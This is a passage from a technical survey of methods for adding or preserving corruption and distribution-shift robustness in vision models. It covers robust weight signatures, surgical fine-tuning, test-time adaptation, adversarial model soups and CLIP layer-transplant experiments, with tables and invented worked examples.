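The term in angle brackets measures how the loss changes when the tensor moves a little towards the ordinary fine-tuned model. If that movement lowers the loss, the term is negative and gradient descent raises α_p. Sometimes the fitted blend has a higher loss than the better of the two models. Jain and colleagues then restart the fit close to that model, with coefficients of 0.99 or 0.01.

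The network has about 182 million weights but only 499 mixing coefficients: 152 for the image encoder, 149 for the text encoder, 195 for the audio encoder and 3 for scaling constants. AlphaWiSE fits them on 840 stored examples plus a sample from the current phase. After fitting, the blend is a single network of the usual size.

Jain and colleagues found that AlphaWiSE did better than a fixed blend of the same two models on 25 of 36 retrieval measures, which suggests a modest advantage over a fixed coefficient. It also beat the better of the two models on 13 of 18 average measures. These measures concern retrieval of old and new classes, so the results don't show whether learned coefficients would help an image classifier under distribution shift.

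A set of 499 coefficients can always fit the examples at least as well as a single α, which is the special case in which all 499 are equal, but this guarantee applies only to the loss on those examples. Xue and Xu's defence of tuning on the test sets relied on α being one number, and it would be much weaker for 499 numbers and a few hundred examples. Learned coefficients also don't solve the problem of an unknown shift. If we fitted them to ordinary ImageNet photographs, the loss would not reward keeping a tensor close to the original merely because that helps with sketches or fog.

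### A coefficient for each image

In the ViT-B/16 table, the best α is about 0.3 for ImageNet-A and 0.7 for ImageNet-V2, so a model used on both kinds of image would benefit from a different α for each. DaWin, from 2025, sets α separately for each test image without further training or labels. It gives more weight to the model whose prediction has lower entropy, meaning that its probability is more concentrated on a few classes.

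This strengthens an effect that a fixed α already has, since the model with the larger margin tends to determine the prediction when the two disagree. A per-image coefficient also requires more computation, because both models have to process the image before the user can calculate α, and the blended network then has to process it again. DaWin reduces this computation by grouping images with similar coefficients so that they can share a blend.

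The method depends on certainty being a good guide to accuracy. Fine-tuning can make it an unreliable one, as it did for Lin and colleagues' overconfident CLIP model on ImageNet-A. A coefficient based on certainty alone could weight such a model heavily on images it is likely to get wrong. Softening the model's predictions first, as Lin and colleagues did for a fixed blend, should reduce this risk.

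## Adding corruption robustness by changing the early layers

PAINT, WiSE-FT and 1-LI can preserve a model's existing robustness, but a network trained only on clean photographs may have little to preserve. Other methods change the weights to increase a network's accuracy on corrupted images. Several of them focus on the layers nearest the input, which respond to the edges and fine textures that noise and blur alter. The gains can be large, but these methods need something that PAINT and 1-LI do not, usually examples of the corruption.

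### Extracting a robust weight signature

Cai, Zhang and Wang (2023), in *Robust Weight Signatures*, tried to isolate the part of a network's weights that makes it robust to a given corruption. They start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, with weights θ_init, and train two copies of it. One copy trains on a clean dataset and ends at θ_std. The other trains on the same dataset with corruption c added to the images, and ends at θ_c. The two weight changes are

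v_base = θ_std − θ_init and v_c = θ_c − θ_init.

Both copies have to learn the dataset's classes, so part of the change should be common to both. The robust weight signature (RWS) is what is left of v_c after subtracting its projection on v_base:

RWS_c = v_c − [(v_c · v_base)/(v_base · v_base)] v_base.

Adding the signature to the clean-trained network gives the patched network, θ_std + α·RWS_c.

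For example, suppose an invented network has two weights, with θ_init = (1, 1), θ_std = (4, 2) and θ_c = (5, 4). Then v_base = (3, 1) and v_c = (4, 3). Their dot product is 15 and v_base · v_base is 10, so the projection of v_c onto v_base is 1.5 × (3, 1) = (4.5, 1.5). The signature is (4, 3) − (4.5, 1.5) = (−0.5, 1.5), which is at right angles to v_base. At α = 1, the patched network has weights (3.5, 3.5).

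Here α scales the signature. It is not quite a mixing coefficient, because α = 0 gives the clean-trained network but α = 1 does not give the corruption-trained network, which is at (5, 4).

Cai and colleagues also tried plain subtraction, θ_c − θ_std, as in task arithmetic. They report, without giving figures, that it did not produce effective signatures and worked especially badly when they combined several. Adding θ_c − θ_std to θ_std across every layer just gives the corruption-trained network, so the failure must come from using only some of the layers or from adding several differences together. In the example, the plain difference is (1, 2), which is the signature plus half of v_base. Adding four such differences would add 2v_base to a network that already contains v_base, which could explain why the combinations worked poorly.

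Signatures worked poorly when both copies started from the same random weights, probably because long training moved them too far apart. Training the clean network first and starting the corruption-trained ones from it did work. In that case v_base is zero, so the projection removes nothing and the signature is the plain difference. The projection therefore seems to matter mainly when the two networks have trained separately from an earlier start.

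By default, the patch includes only the signature's first five layers. In VGG16 on Tiny-ImageNet, these layers account for more than 65% of the signature's total norm, with each layer's norm measured relative to that of the clean-trained weights.

### Gains on corrupted images

Cai and colleagues tested VGG16 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet (small pictures from 200 of ImageNet's classes), and ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet. They used 19 corruption types at severity 5 for both training and testing. The table gives the average accuracy on corrupted images.

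| Dataset and network | Clean-trained | One network trained on all 19 corruptions | Clean-trained plus matching signature | Separate network for each corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 65.4% | 84.3% | 84.9% | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 36.8% | 57.0% | 58.8% | 64.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, VGG16 | 23.6% | 43.6% | 44.7% | 51.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 29.7% | 48.0% | 52.8% | 56.0% |

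The signatures raise accuracy by 19 to 23 points over the clean-trained network. Separate networks add another 3 to 7 points but take up far more storage. Twenty VGG16 networks for CIFAR-10 take up 1,178 megabytes, while one network and 19 signatures, rounded to 16 bits per number, take up 80 megabytes.

The results in the last two columns depend on the user knowing which corruption is present and loading the matching weights. The single network trained on all 19 corruptions can be used without this information, and on CIFAR-10 it scores only about half a point below the signatures. A camera system might detect fog or darkness with a sensor, but it would sometimes choose the wrong signature. Cai and colleagues expect the resulting loss to be mild because similar corruptions have similar signatures, but they did not test this.

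The signatures do not improve clean accuracy. The paper lists 92.6% clean accuracy for both the clean-trained and the patched CIFAR-10 network only because it assumes the user removes the signature before classifying clean images. With the signature left in, clean accuracy falls as α rises. The network trained on all corruptions can't be switched back, and its clean accuracy is 3 to 9 points below that of the clean-trained network.

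The gains vary a lot between corruptions. On CIFAR-10, the signature for reduced contrast raises accuracy from 41.3% to 78.8%, while the one for brightness raises it from 88.4% to 90.9%. For JPEG compression, none of the four networks gains more than 3.6 points. Each test uses the corruption that its signature came from, so the results don't measure robustness to unfamiliar corruptions.

Including every layer of the signature often makes the patch worse. Accuracy on corrupted images falls from 84.9% with five layers to 75.4% with all of them on CIFAR-10, and from 58.8% to 52.6% on CIFAR-100. For ResNet-50, using all layers is slightly better, at 53.6% against 52.8%. The five-layer rule therefore suits VGG16 better than convolutional networks in general.

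### Scaling, combining and reusing signatures

The best α depends on how strong the corruption is. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, patched networks did best at α = 0.9 or 1 on severity 5 images and at α = 0.6 on severity 3 images. A user can therefore adjust one stored signature for light or heavy fog without further training, but loses some clean accuracy.

Signatures can also be added together, each with its own coefficient. Cai and colleagues combined the signatures for motion blur, Gaussian blur, fog and contrast in a VGG16 trained on Tiny-ImageNet. By changing the coefficients, they produced networks that were better at handling one or another of the four corruptions, with little loss of accuracy on clean images or other corruptions.

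Signatures for related corruptions, such as different kinds of noise, point in similar directions. They are also similar across datasets. For the same corruption, the cosine similarity between the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 signatures was above 0.5 and sometimes reached 0.8, while different corruptions mostly gave values between 0.1 and 0.2. This suggested that a signature from one dataset might work on a network trained on another:

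| Source of the signature | CIFAR-10 network | CIFAR-100 network | Tiny-ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signature | 65.4% | 36.8% | 23.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.8% | 55.7% | 32.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.0% | 58.6% | 33.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 71.4% | 44.9% | 44.3% |

Every transfer improves on the clean-trained network. Between the two CIFAR datasets, a signature from the other dataset works nearly as well as the network's own, but the CIFAR signatures give a Tiny-ImageNet network less than half the gain it gets from its own signature.

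The same approach gave a smaller gain on full ImageNet. A clean-trained VGG16 classified 11.1% of corrupted images correctly, and borrowing signatures from Tiny-ImageNet raised this to 17.5%. Training on corrupted ImageNet images with the same amount of computation reached 14.5%, so borrowing signatures worked better when computation was limited.

### Surgical fine-tuning

A robust weight signature requires a full training run for every corruption. Lee and colleagues studied a method that requires less training, which they call surgical fine-tuning. It fine-tunes one block of layers on a small number of labelled images from the shifted test distribution and freezes the rest. 1-LI also trains part of a network, but on images of a new task, whereas surgical fine-tuning usually keeps the same classes and trains on images that show the shift itself.

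For CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, they took a ResNet-26 trained on clean images and tuned it on 1,000 images with one corruption at severity 5. They then tested it on other images with the same corruption, and repeated this for 14 corruption types. On ImageNet-C they tuned a ResNet-50 on 5,000 images, five per class. The other datasets in the table have different kinds of shift:

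| Dataset | What changes | Before tuning | All layers | Best block | Which block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | pixels | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% | first |
| ImageNet-C | pixels | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% | first |
| Entity-30 | subtypes within a class, such as different vegetables | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% | middle |
| CIFAR-Flip | labels, with class y renamed 9 − y | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% | last layer |

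On CIFAR-10-C, tuning only the first block beats tuning the whole network by almost 3 points. It gains about 30 points over the original model, so most of the improvement comes from training on labelled corrupted images and only about a tenth from choosing the right block. On ImageNet-C, the choice of block adds 0.9 points to a gain of more than 32. The first block's advantage on CIFAR-10-C also shrinks as the number of training images grows, which suggests that freezing the other layers helps mainly by preventing overfitting.

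A more controlled experiment added random noise to the weights of one block of a CIFAR-10 network, then tuned different parts of the network to repair the damage. When the first block was damaged, tuning only that block gave 92.5% accuracy, compared with 87.8% for tuning the whole network and 33.7% for tuning only the last layer. When the third block was damaged, tuning only that block gave 92.1% and tuning the whole network gave 92.0%. Freezing the undamaged layers therefore made a large difference only when the damage was in the first block.

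Finding the best block by trial takes one training run per block. Lee and colleagues also tested an automatic rule, Auto-RGN, which gives each weight tensor a learning rate proportional to the size of its gradient divided by the size of its weights. In one run it reached 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 51.2% on ImageNet-C. Both results fall between those of full fine-tuning and the best block.

Lee and colleagues measured accuracy only on the shifted images, so it is unknown whether tuning the block reduces accuracy on clean ones. A user could blend the tuned block with its original, as in 1-LI, to limit any loss, but Lee and colleagues did not test this.

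### Why the first layer can undo a corruption

The theory behind surgical fine-tuning uses a network with two layers, f(x) = vᵀσ(Bx), where B holds the first layer's weights, v the last layer's, and σ is ReLU. Suppose a corruption turns every image x into Ax, where A is an invertible matrix. Changing the first layer to BA⁻¹ repairs the network exactly, because

vᵀσ(BA⁻¹Ax) = vᵀσ(Bx).

Changing the last layer may not be enough. Suppose all the entries of Bx are positive and A reverses the sign of every pixel value. The entries then become negative, ReLU sets them all to zero, and no choice of v can recover the lost information. If instead the images stay the same but every correct output is multiplied by a number t, changing the last layer to tv solves the problem, while changing the first layer may fail.

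Some forms of blur and brightness change fit this description. Pixelation doesn't, because it destroys information, so A has no inverse. Random noise doesn't either, because it differs from image to image.

This argument shows that tuning the first layer alone can be sufficient, but not that it is better than tuning everything. Lee and colleagues prove that it can be better in a theorem about two-layer networks without ReLU. The theorem assumes that the shifted images contain some directions that were absent from the original training data, and that there are too few labelled examples to cover all the old directions. Under these conditions, tuning the first layer can reach zero loss on the shifted distribution, while full fine-tuning never does.

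A small invented example shows why. Suppose a network computes v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), with v = 1, b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0 after pretraining. The correct output is x₁ + 2x₂, but x₂ was always zero in the original data. We then fine-tune only on examples with x₁ = 0. If v is frozen, b₂ rises to 2 and the network is correct for every input. If all the weights can change, gradient descent with very small steps raises v to about 1.60 and b₂ to about 1.25. Their product is 2, so the network is correct on the new examples. But for x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the output rises from the correct value of 1 to about 1.60.

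This is catastrophic forgetting in its simplest form. The theorem proves that such cases exist but doesn't establish how often they occur in large networks.

### Adapting without labels

Labelled images of the corruption are often unavailable, but a deployed model receives many unlabelled ones, which test-time adaptation uses to adjust the weights. Lee and colleagues tried this with a method called MEMO. For each test image, MEMO makes 32 altered copies, averages the network's predictions for them, and changes the weights to make the average more certain before classifying the image. The network can return to its original weights after each image or, in online adaptation, accumulate the changes.

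| Weights that adapt | CIFAR-10-C, reset | CIFAR-10-C, online | ImageNet-C, reset | ImageNet-C, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 67.8% | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| All | 71.7% | 69.7% | 47.8% | 1.8% |
| First layer | 69.0% | 75.4% | 46.6% | 46.4% |
| First block | – | – | 46.7% | 49.0% |
| Last layer | 67.9% | 67.8% | 46.5% | 46.5% |

In online adaptation on ImageNet-C, changing every weight lowers accuracy from 46.5% to 1.8%, while changing only the first block raises it to 49.0%, with gains on all 14 corruption types tested. Resetting the weights after every image prevents the large drop in accuracy, and changing every weight then works better than changing only the first block. In these tests, changing the early layers works better online because errors accumulate less harmfully there.

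The settings may also partly explain the size of the collapse. The ImageNet-C runs used settings from the original work on MEMO, which reset the weights after each image. On CIFAR-10-C, Lee and colleagues searched for suitable settings, and adapting all the weights online still gained about two points over the original model.

*A Layer Selection Approach to Test Time Adaptation* (Sahoo, ElAraby and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar collapse with other adaptation methods and convolutional networks. On a sequence of CIFAR-10-C corruptions, adapting all layers to the network's own predicted labels raised the error rate from 43.5% to 88.7%. The paper's method, GALA, usually updates one layer per image. It picks the layer whose proposed change best aligns with that layer's total change so far, and skips the update if no layer aligns closely enough. This lowered the error rate to 28.7%.

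In their tests on natural shifts, however, the best block of a ResNet-18 to adapt changed with the shift and, for the same shift, with the loss function. A fixed rule that favours early layers may therefore not pick the best block, even in convolutional networks.

It may still be possible to choose layers before seeing the test corruption. *FORGE* (2026), a method for small devices, ranks a network's layers using one set of synthetic corruptions and tests the choice on others. On CIFAR-10-C, adapting the best 8 of 21 layers recovered 19.6 points of accuracy, compared with 18.4 for all 21. Five of the six most important layers were the same for both sets of corruptions.

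### Blending classifiers trained against different attacks

Another way to add robustness is to blend whole networks that are already robust in different ways. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, used adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to cause errors. The limit on these alterations can apply to the largest change in any pixel value (ℓ∞), the overall Euclidean size of the change (ℓ2) or the sum of the absolute changes (ℓ1). They first trained a ViT-B/16 against ℓ∞ attacks, then fine-tuned three copies of it, one against ℓ2 attacks, one against ℓ1 attacks and one on ordinary images. The blend is a weighted sum of the four networks, with coefficients that add up to 1 but may be negative, so it can lie beyond the networks as well as between them. Croce and colleagues tried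 460 combinations of coefficients and used 1,000 labelled images from each test set to choose either the best combination for each set or the one with the best average.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.6% | 64.5% | 47.9% | 28.0% | 34.4% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial training (the common start) | 76.9% | 55.4% | 55.8% | 12.4% | 40.1% |
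| One blend for all sets | 82.5% | 66.8% | 53.8% | 34.3% | 39.8% |
| A separate blend for each set | 82.3% | 69.3% | 56.4% | 38.3% | 40.7% |

On ImageNet-C, the separate blend is 13.9 points more accurate than the common start and 4.9 points more accurate than an ordinarily trained network. The second comparison is more useful because few people would otherwise use the ℓ∞ network on such images. A single blend for all the test sets is still 2.4 points more accurate than the ordinarily trained network, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. AdvProp, which trains one network on clean and adversarial images together, reaches 70.4% on ImageNet-C, higher than either blend, but its balance between kinds of robustness can't be changed after training.

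The best coefficients also depend on the corruption. The best blends moved towards the ℓ1 network as pixelation became more severe, and towards the ℓ∞ network as JPEG compression became more severe. About 100 labelled images were enough to choose good coefficients, far fewer than Lee and colleagues used to tune layers on ImageNet-C.

### What the methods require

PAINT and 1-LI work without any corrupted images, whereas the methods that add robustness need some information about the corruption:

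| Method | Data for changing the weights | Further requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Robust weight signatures | a labelled training set in a clean version and in one corrupted version per signature | knowing which corruption is present |
| Surgical fine-tuning | labelled images with the shift | held-out shifted images for choosing the block |
| Online adaptation with MEMO | unlabelled test images | extra computation for every image |
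| Blending adversarially trained networks | clean images, altered by attacks during training | about 100 labelled shifted images for choosing the coefficients |

These requirements explain much of the contrast with the 1-LI experiments, where the ImageNet-C curves fell. Signatures don't teach the model a new task, so the gains here don't show that they are a better way to patch a model for one.

### Tests on vision transformers

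Much of the evidence for tuning early layers comes from convolutional networks, though the ImageNet-C result with MEMO used a small vision transformer. Lee and colleagues also tuned CLIP models that they had first trained on the original data of Camelyon17, the tumour dataset, and FMoW, the satellite images. The new hospital's images in Camelyon17 differ partly in lighting, so the shift is somewhat like a corruption, whereas the shift in FMoW comes more from differences in buildings between regions. The embedding layer in the table is the transformer's first layer, which turns image tiles into vectors.

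| Layers tuned | Camelyon17, ViT-B/16, SGD | Camelyon17, ViT-B/16, AdamW | FMoW, ViT-B/16, AdamW | FMoW, ViT-L/14, AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 96.2% | 41.7% | 50.3% |
| All | 92.3% | 96.4% | 29.2% | 52.9% |
| Embedding layer | 95.6% | 96.9% | 41.8% | 50.1% |
| First three blocks | 92.5% | 95.0% | 26.7% | 51.6% |
| Last three blocks | 87.5% | 96.6% | 46.1% | 52.4% |

On Camelyon17, the embedding layer is clearly the best choice with SGD, but with AdamW the model is so accurate before tuning that no choice of layers adds even one point. On FMoW, tuning the last three blocks works best for the smaller model, but for ViT-L/14 tuning all layers does at least as well. How much it helps to pick the right layers therefore depends on the optimiser and the model as well as on the shift.

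A recent test with ImageNet-C supports tuning fairly early layers, but not the first. *ZOTTA* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) adapted an ImageNet-trained ViT-Base to unlabelled images at severity 5, changing only the normalisation scale and shift weights in three neighbouring layers at a time. Updating layers 3 to 5 worked better than updating all layers, while updating layers 6 to 8 worked worse. Changing layer 0 noticeably lowered accuracy. The complete method, with layers 3 to 5, raised average accuracy from 55.5% to 66.6%.

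One reason for caution is that ZOTTA estimates gradients by adding random changes to the weights and comparing the losses. These estimates become noisier as the number of weights grows, so updating fewer layers helps, whichever layers they are. That can't explain why layers 3 to 5 beat layers 6 to 8, since both groups have the same number of weights. Updating only late layers was also a poor choice for EATA, which computes ordinary gradients. Zhang and colleagues found that adapting the normalisation weights of only the last two blocks gave 59.4%, compared with 66.5% for adapting all the normalisation weights.

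In *Mint* (2025), another test-time method, adapting an early layer of CLIP had practically no advantage over adapting a late one, in contrast to the previous result. On CIFAR-10-C, a ViT-B/32 scored 63.6% when only the first layer was adapted and 63.4% when only the last block was. Adapting the normalisation layers throughout the encoder gave 71.0%, so the type of weight mattered much more than its depth in this comparison.

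Early layers are not always the best ones to update, even when labels are available. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) studies adaptation in which a person labels selected test images. When the network learned from one label at a time, updating only the last layer was most stable, and adapting intermediate or deeper layers often reduced accuracy. One label provides much less information than the 1,000 images used for surgical fine-tuning on CIFAR-10-C, and the last layer may be the safest to update with so little data.

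*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating the first step of the signature method, which is to train on one corruption. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned all of an ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 on 10,000 blurred or noisy pictures. The strongest blur training raised accuracy on new blurred pictures from 64.9% to 75.3%, with little or no change on clean images. Training on either blur or noise did not help with the other, so a transformer patched this way would probably also need a separate weight change for each family of corruptions. Gao and colleagues did not extract signatures from their networks, so their experiment does not show whether the first few layers of the weight change would have been enough.

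## What the experiments show about where robustness is stored

In the 1-LI experiments, the loss of ImageNet-C accuracy depended on which layer of CLIP was edited, and in surgical fine-tuning, tuning the first block worked best for adapting to corrupted images. These results suggest that a network stores its robustness in particular layers. But "stored in layer *l*" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

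### Four meanings of "stored"

| Claim about layer *l* | Experiment that tests it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changing it destroys robustness | damage or reset the layer in a robust network | 1-LI |
| Tuning it can add robustness | train only this layer of a fragile network | surgical fine-tuning |
| Transplanting it transfers robustness | copy the layer from a robust network into a fragile one | module replacement in CLIP |
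| Robust and fragile networks differ most there | compare weights or outputs layer by layer | similarity measurements in CLIP |

Robust weight signatures come close to a transplant, because they copy part of a corruption-trained network's weight change into a clean-trained one.

A small invented network shows how one of the claims can be true while another is false. Suppose each picture consists of a signal s, which shows the object, and a disturbance n. The first layer multiplies the disturbance by a and the second multiplies it by b, so the network outputs s + abn, while the correct output is s. A fragile network has a = 1 and b = 1, and a robust one has a = 0 and b = 5.

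| Test | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Reset this layer of the robust network to its fragile value | output s + 5n, robustness lost | output s, no harm |
| Tune this layer of the fragile network | a = 0 makes it robust | b = 0 makes it robust |
| Copy this layer from the robust network into the fragile one | output s, robustness transferred | output s + 5n, worse than before |
| Difference between the two networks' weights | 1 | 4 |

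Resetting and transplanting both indicate that robustness is stored in the first layer. Comparing the weights would suggest the second layer instead, and either layer would be a reasonable choice for tuning.

Copying layers and resetting them can also give conflicting results. If the robust network has a = 0 and b = 0, copying either layer into the fragile network makes it robust. But resetting just one layer in the robust network doesn't reduce its robustness, because the other still removes the disturbance, so resetting layers one at a time would not show that either layer contributes.

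### Replacing CLIP's modules one by one

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct transplant experiment on CLIP in *What Makes VLMs Robust?* They used standard CLIP and two versions fine-tuned by adversarial training, FARE and TeCoA. Starting at the input, they copied modules from a robust version into standard CLIP, keeping all earlier replacements. After each step they measured accuracy on attacked images, in which each pixel value could change by at most 4/255 of its full range.

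On Caltech256, a collection of object photographs, standard CLIP scored 88.1% on the ordinary images and 0% under attack. Copying only FARE's embedding layer into it raised accuracy under attack to 55.0%. Adding the attention module of the first block raised it to 80.7%, and copying the rest of the network added little. Nie and colleagues found the same pattern with TeCoA and on four other collections of everyday objects.

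On photographs of flowers, food and cars, copying more of the middle and late modules from the robust model lowered both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since the adversarial fine-tuning had used only ImageNet pictures.

The order of replacement somewhat weakens the evidence that robustness is stored in the early layers. The modules nearest the input were replaced first, so later ones could add only the accuracy that was left. In the invented network with a = 0 and b = 0, all the robustness would appear to come from the first layer if the layers were replaced from the front, and from the second if they were replaced from the back. Repeating the CLIP experiment from the back, or replacing each module on its own, would show whether the early modules matter more than the later ones.

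The attacks also look weaker than expected. TeCoA's average accuracy over 16 datasets was 49.6% on clean images. Under one common attack, it was 48.7%, 48.6% and 48.4% as the maximum permitted pixel change rose from 1/255 to 2/255 and 4/255. An attack designed for a particular network normally lowers accuracy more when it can change the pixels more. The flat results would be easier to explain if the attacked images had been made to fool standard CLIP and then reused on the other models. In that case, the transplanted modules stop attacks that work on standard CLIP, but an attack designed for the hybrid network might still succeed.

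### How the first modules might block an attack

Nie and colleagues explain the two steps separately. CLIP's embedding layer applies a set of small filters to each tile of the image. The Fourier transform of a filter gives its response to each spatial frequency, where low frequencies correspond to broad shapes and high frequencies to fine texture. They computed the change

ΔS(u, v) = |F(W_FARE)(u, v)| − |F(W_CLIP)(u, v)|,

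where F is the Fourier transform, W the filter weights, and u and v the horizontal and vertical frequencies. The change was positive at low frequencies and close to zero or negative at high ones. FARE's embedding layer therefore works partly as a low-pass filter, which weakens the fine patterns typical of adversarial attacks.

The first attention module of FARE, the robust model, gives nearly the same output for every image. Nie and colleagues compared the module's output for a plain white image with its outputs for 500 random images. The average cosine similarity was 0.95 in FARE and 0.37 in standard CLIP. Because the output barely changes in FARE, an attack can't do much through this module. The image still reaches the later blocks because each block adds the attention module's output to the block's input.

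To test this account, they imitated both effects in standard CLIP without changing its weights. They blurred the image slightly with a Gaussian filter and mixed a fixed array of numbers into the output of the first attention module.

| Added to standard CLIP | Caltech256, clean | Caltech256, attacked | EuroSAT, clean | EuroSAT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.1% | 0.0% | 54.8% | 0.0% |
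| Fixed attention output | 88.3% | 44.2% | 42.2% | 1.8% |
| Filter | 87.3% | 57.5% | 52.0% | 16.8% |
| Both | 86.9% | 82.5% | 46.2% | 36.7% |

On Caltech256, the filter alone gives about the same accuracy under attack as FARE's embedding layer, and both additions together do about as well as the two transplanted modules. These results support the proposed mechanism, although the doubt about the attacks applies here too. Clean accuracy falls slightly on Caltech256 but by 8.6 points on EuroSAT's satellite images.

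These results all concern adversarial attacks and may not carry over to ImageNet-C. A low-pass filter should remove some Gaussian noise, much of which is at high frequencies, but it can't restore detail lost to blur, and it leaves fog and reduced contrast mostly unchanged. *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) notes that adversarially trained networks are exceptionally vulnerable to changes in contrast, brightness and fog. Croce and colleagues' ℓ∞ network likewise did worse on ImageNet-C than the ordinary one.

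### Where robust and fragile models differ

Nie and colleagues also compared the layers' outputs using centered kernel alignment, the similarity measure from the PAINT experiments. The first block of the robust models did not resemble any layer of standard CLIP. Standard CLIP's early blocks were most similar to the third to sixth blocks of the robust models, so the robust models may process edges and textures later than standard CLIP does.

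Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, found the largest differences at the other end of the network. They compared CLIP models with versions fine-tuned on ImageNet, which have less effective robustness to natural shifts, and similarity between the two often dropped sharply in the last layer. The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of training and robustness. Neither shows that the layer that differs most is responsible for the robustness. Fine-tuning on ImageNet trains the model to separate 1,000 classes, which could change the last layer's output whether or not robustness suffers. That output also reflects every weight change in the earlier layers.

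### Two measures along the WiSE-FT line

Crabbé and colleagues looked for signs of robustness in the image vector h that the encoder produces. One measure was its kurtosis,

(1/d) Σ_i [(h_i − μ)/σ]⁴,

where d is the number of entries, μ their mean and σ their standard deviation. Normally distributed entries give a value of about 3, and a few extremely large entries give a much higher one. Many robust CLIP models had high values, while the non-robust models in the comparison stayed near 3. The other measure was the number of concepts, such as "flower" or "swirly", that some direction in the vector space could reliably detect. They tested 1,197 concepts.

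They then followed both measures along the line from the original to the fine-tuned weights. For CLIP models pretrained on OpenAI's or LAION's data, effective robustness, kurtosis and the number of concepts all fell gradually as α rose. This is weak evidence of a connection, because any two quantities that change smoothly along a line will be correlated.

Models pretrained on the smaller YFCC-15M and Conceptual-12M collections provide a better test. Their effective robustness peaked at α = 0.4, and both measures began to fall substantially only after about the same point. Accuracy, however, kept rising up to the edited model at α = 1, on both ImageNet and the shifted sets, probably because the original models were so weak.

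The number of concepts a model detects can't be what makes it robust, because some CLIP models trained on ImageNet pictures with captions detected nearly as many concepts as robust CLIP models and had no effective robustness. Kurtosis is a better indicator, since none of the non-robust models had a high value, but a model with low kurtosis can still be robust. Fine-tuning the ViT-B/32 version of CoCa, another image-text model, on ImageNet lowered its kurtosis from 12.0 to 3.6, close to the value for normally distributed entries, but its effective robustness fell only from 24 to 14 points. Both measures are computed from the encoder's final output, so they can't show which layers produced the robustness.

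### Early layers or the whole network?

The evidence that early layers store robustness comes mainly from experiments that change the pixels. The first layers can sometimes undo these changes before they spread to later layers. The module replacement results fit this explanation, as do the gains from surgical fine-tuning and from robust weight signatures restricted to the first five layers.

Natural shifts make the explanation less plausible. No filter turns a sketch of a goldfinch into a photograph of one, so recognising both probably depends on features the network builds over many layers. In the 1-LI experiments, the best layer to edit also changed with the task.

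Another argument that robustness is distributed across layers starts from pretraining. Crabbé and colleagues report that a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on OpenAI's data reached 60% accuracy on ImageNet and 44% on natural shifts. The same architecture trained on captioned ImageNet pictures reached at most 28% and 10%, with no effective robustness. These results show that broad training data matters for robustness, but they don't show where robustness is stored, because training on varied pictures could in principle produce one crucial layer.

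Where robustness is stored probably depends on the kind of robustness. Early layers seem to be a good place to add protection against some changes to pixels. There is little evidence that any single layer holds CLIP's robustness to sketches, paintings and unusual viewpoints.

### What resetting a layer shows

In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) tested how much each layer matters to ordinary accuracy. They trained a network, reset one layer to its initial random weights, and measured the network's accuracy without retraining. They called a layer critical if resetting it ruined the network's accuracy and ambient if resetting it made almost no difference.

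The critical layers were near the input in simple networks and VGGs, but in ResNets they were spread through the network, often at the start of each group of blocks. In a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, resetting a single block other than the first in its group raised the error rate from 31.7% to only 32.4% on average.

Resetting several layers together generally does harm, even when resetting each one alone does not. Resetting all the ambient layers at once usually gave poor results, though about half could be reset jointly if chosen carefully. The later layers can evidently compensate for one another to some extent, as in the invented network with a = 0 and b = 0. If robustness to corrupted images is redundant in the same way, 1-LI could find many layers that can each be edited with little loss of robustness, even though the network depends on them collectively.

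These experiments measured accuracy on ordinary images. If resetting a layer reduces a network to guessing, the network also loses its accuracy on corrupted images, but this doesn't show that the layer has a special role in robustness. Showing that would require testing on ImageNet-C and finding layers whose reset lowers accuracy there by more than the loss of clean accuracy predicts.

### Is a layer that is cheap to edit unimportant?

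Suppose 1-LI changes layer *l* by Δ_l = W_l′ − W_l. If the change is small, the loss on corrupted images rises by about

g_l · Δ_l + ½ Δ_lᵀ H_l Δ_l,

where g_l is the gradient of that loss and H_l its matrix of second derivatives. The cost of the edit therefore depends on how sensitive the layer is, how far its weights moved and in which direction.

In an invented example, fine-tuning moves layer A by 1% of its total size and lowers ImageNet-C accuracy by 1 point. It moves layer B by 4% and lowers accuracy by 2 points. If the damage grew in proportion to the distance, moving A by 4% would lower accuracy by 4 points, twice as much as the same relative change to B, even though A's measured drop is smaller.

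Brown and colleagues gave every layer of CLIP the same learning rate schedule, but some layers may have moved farther than others. AdamW takes steps of similar size for most weights regardless of the size of their gradients, so a layer with small weights can change more in relative terms. Steps in opposite directions also cancel out, which can leave a layer close to where it started. A layer whose edit did little harm may therefore hold little robustness, or it may have moved less. Learned layer coefficients would have the same problem, since a small coefficient doesn't show what the original layer contributes.

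How far a layer moves during training is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues measured this distance for each layer of a small network and found no obvious relation between it and the damage from resetting the layer.

### Random and worst-case changes to one layer

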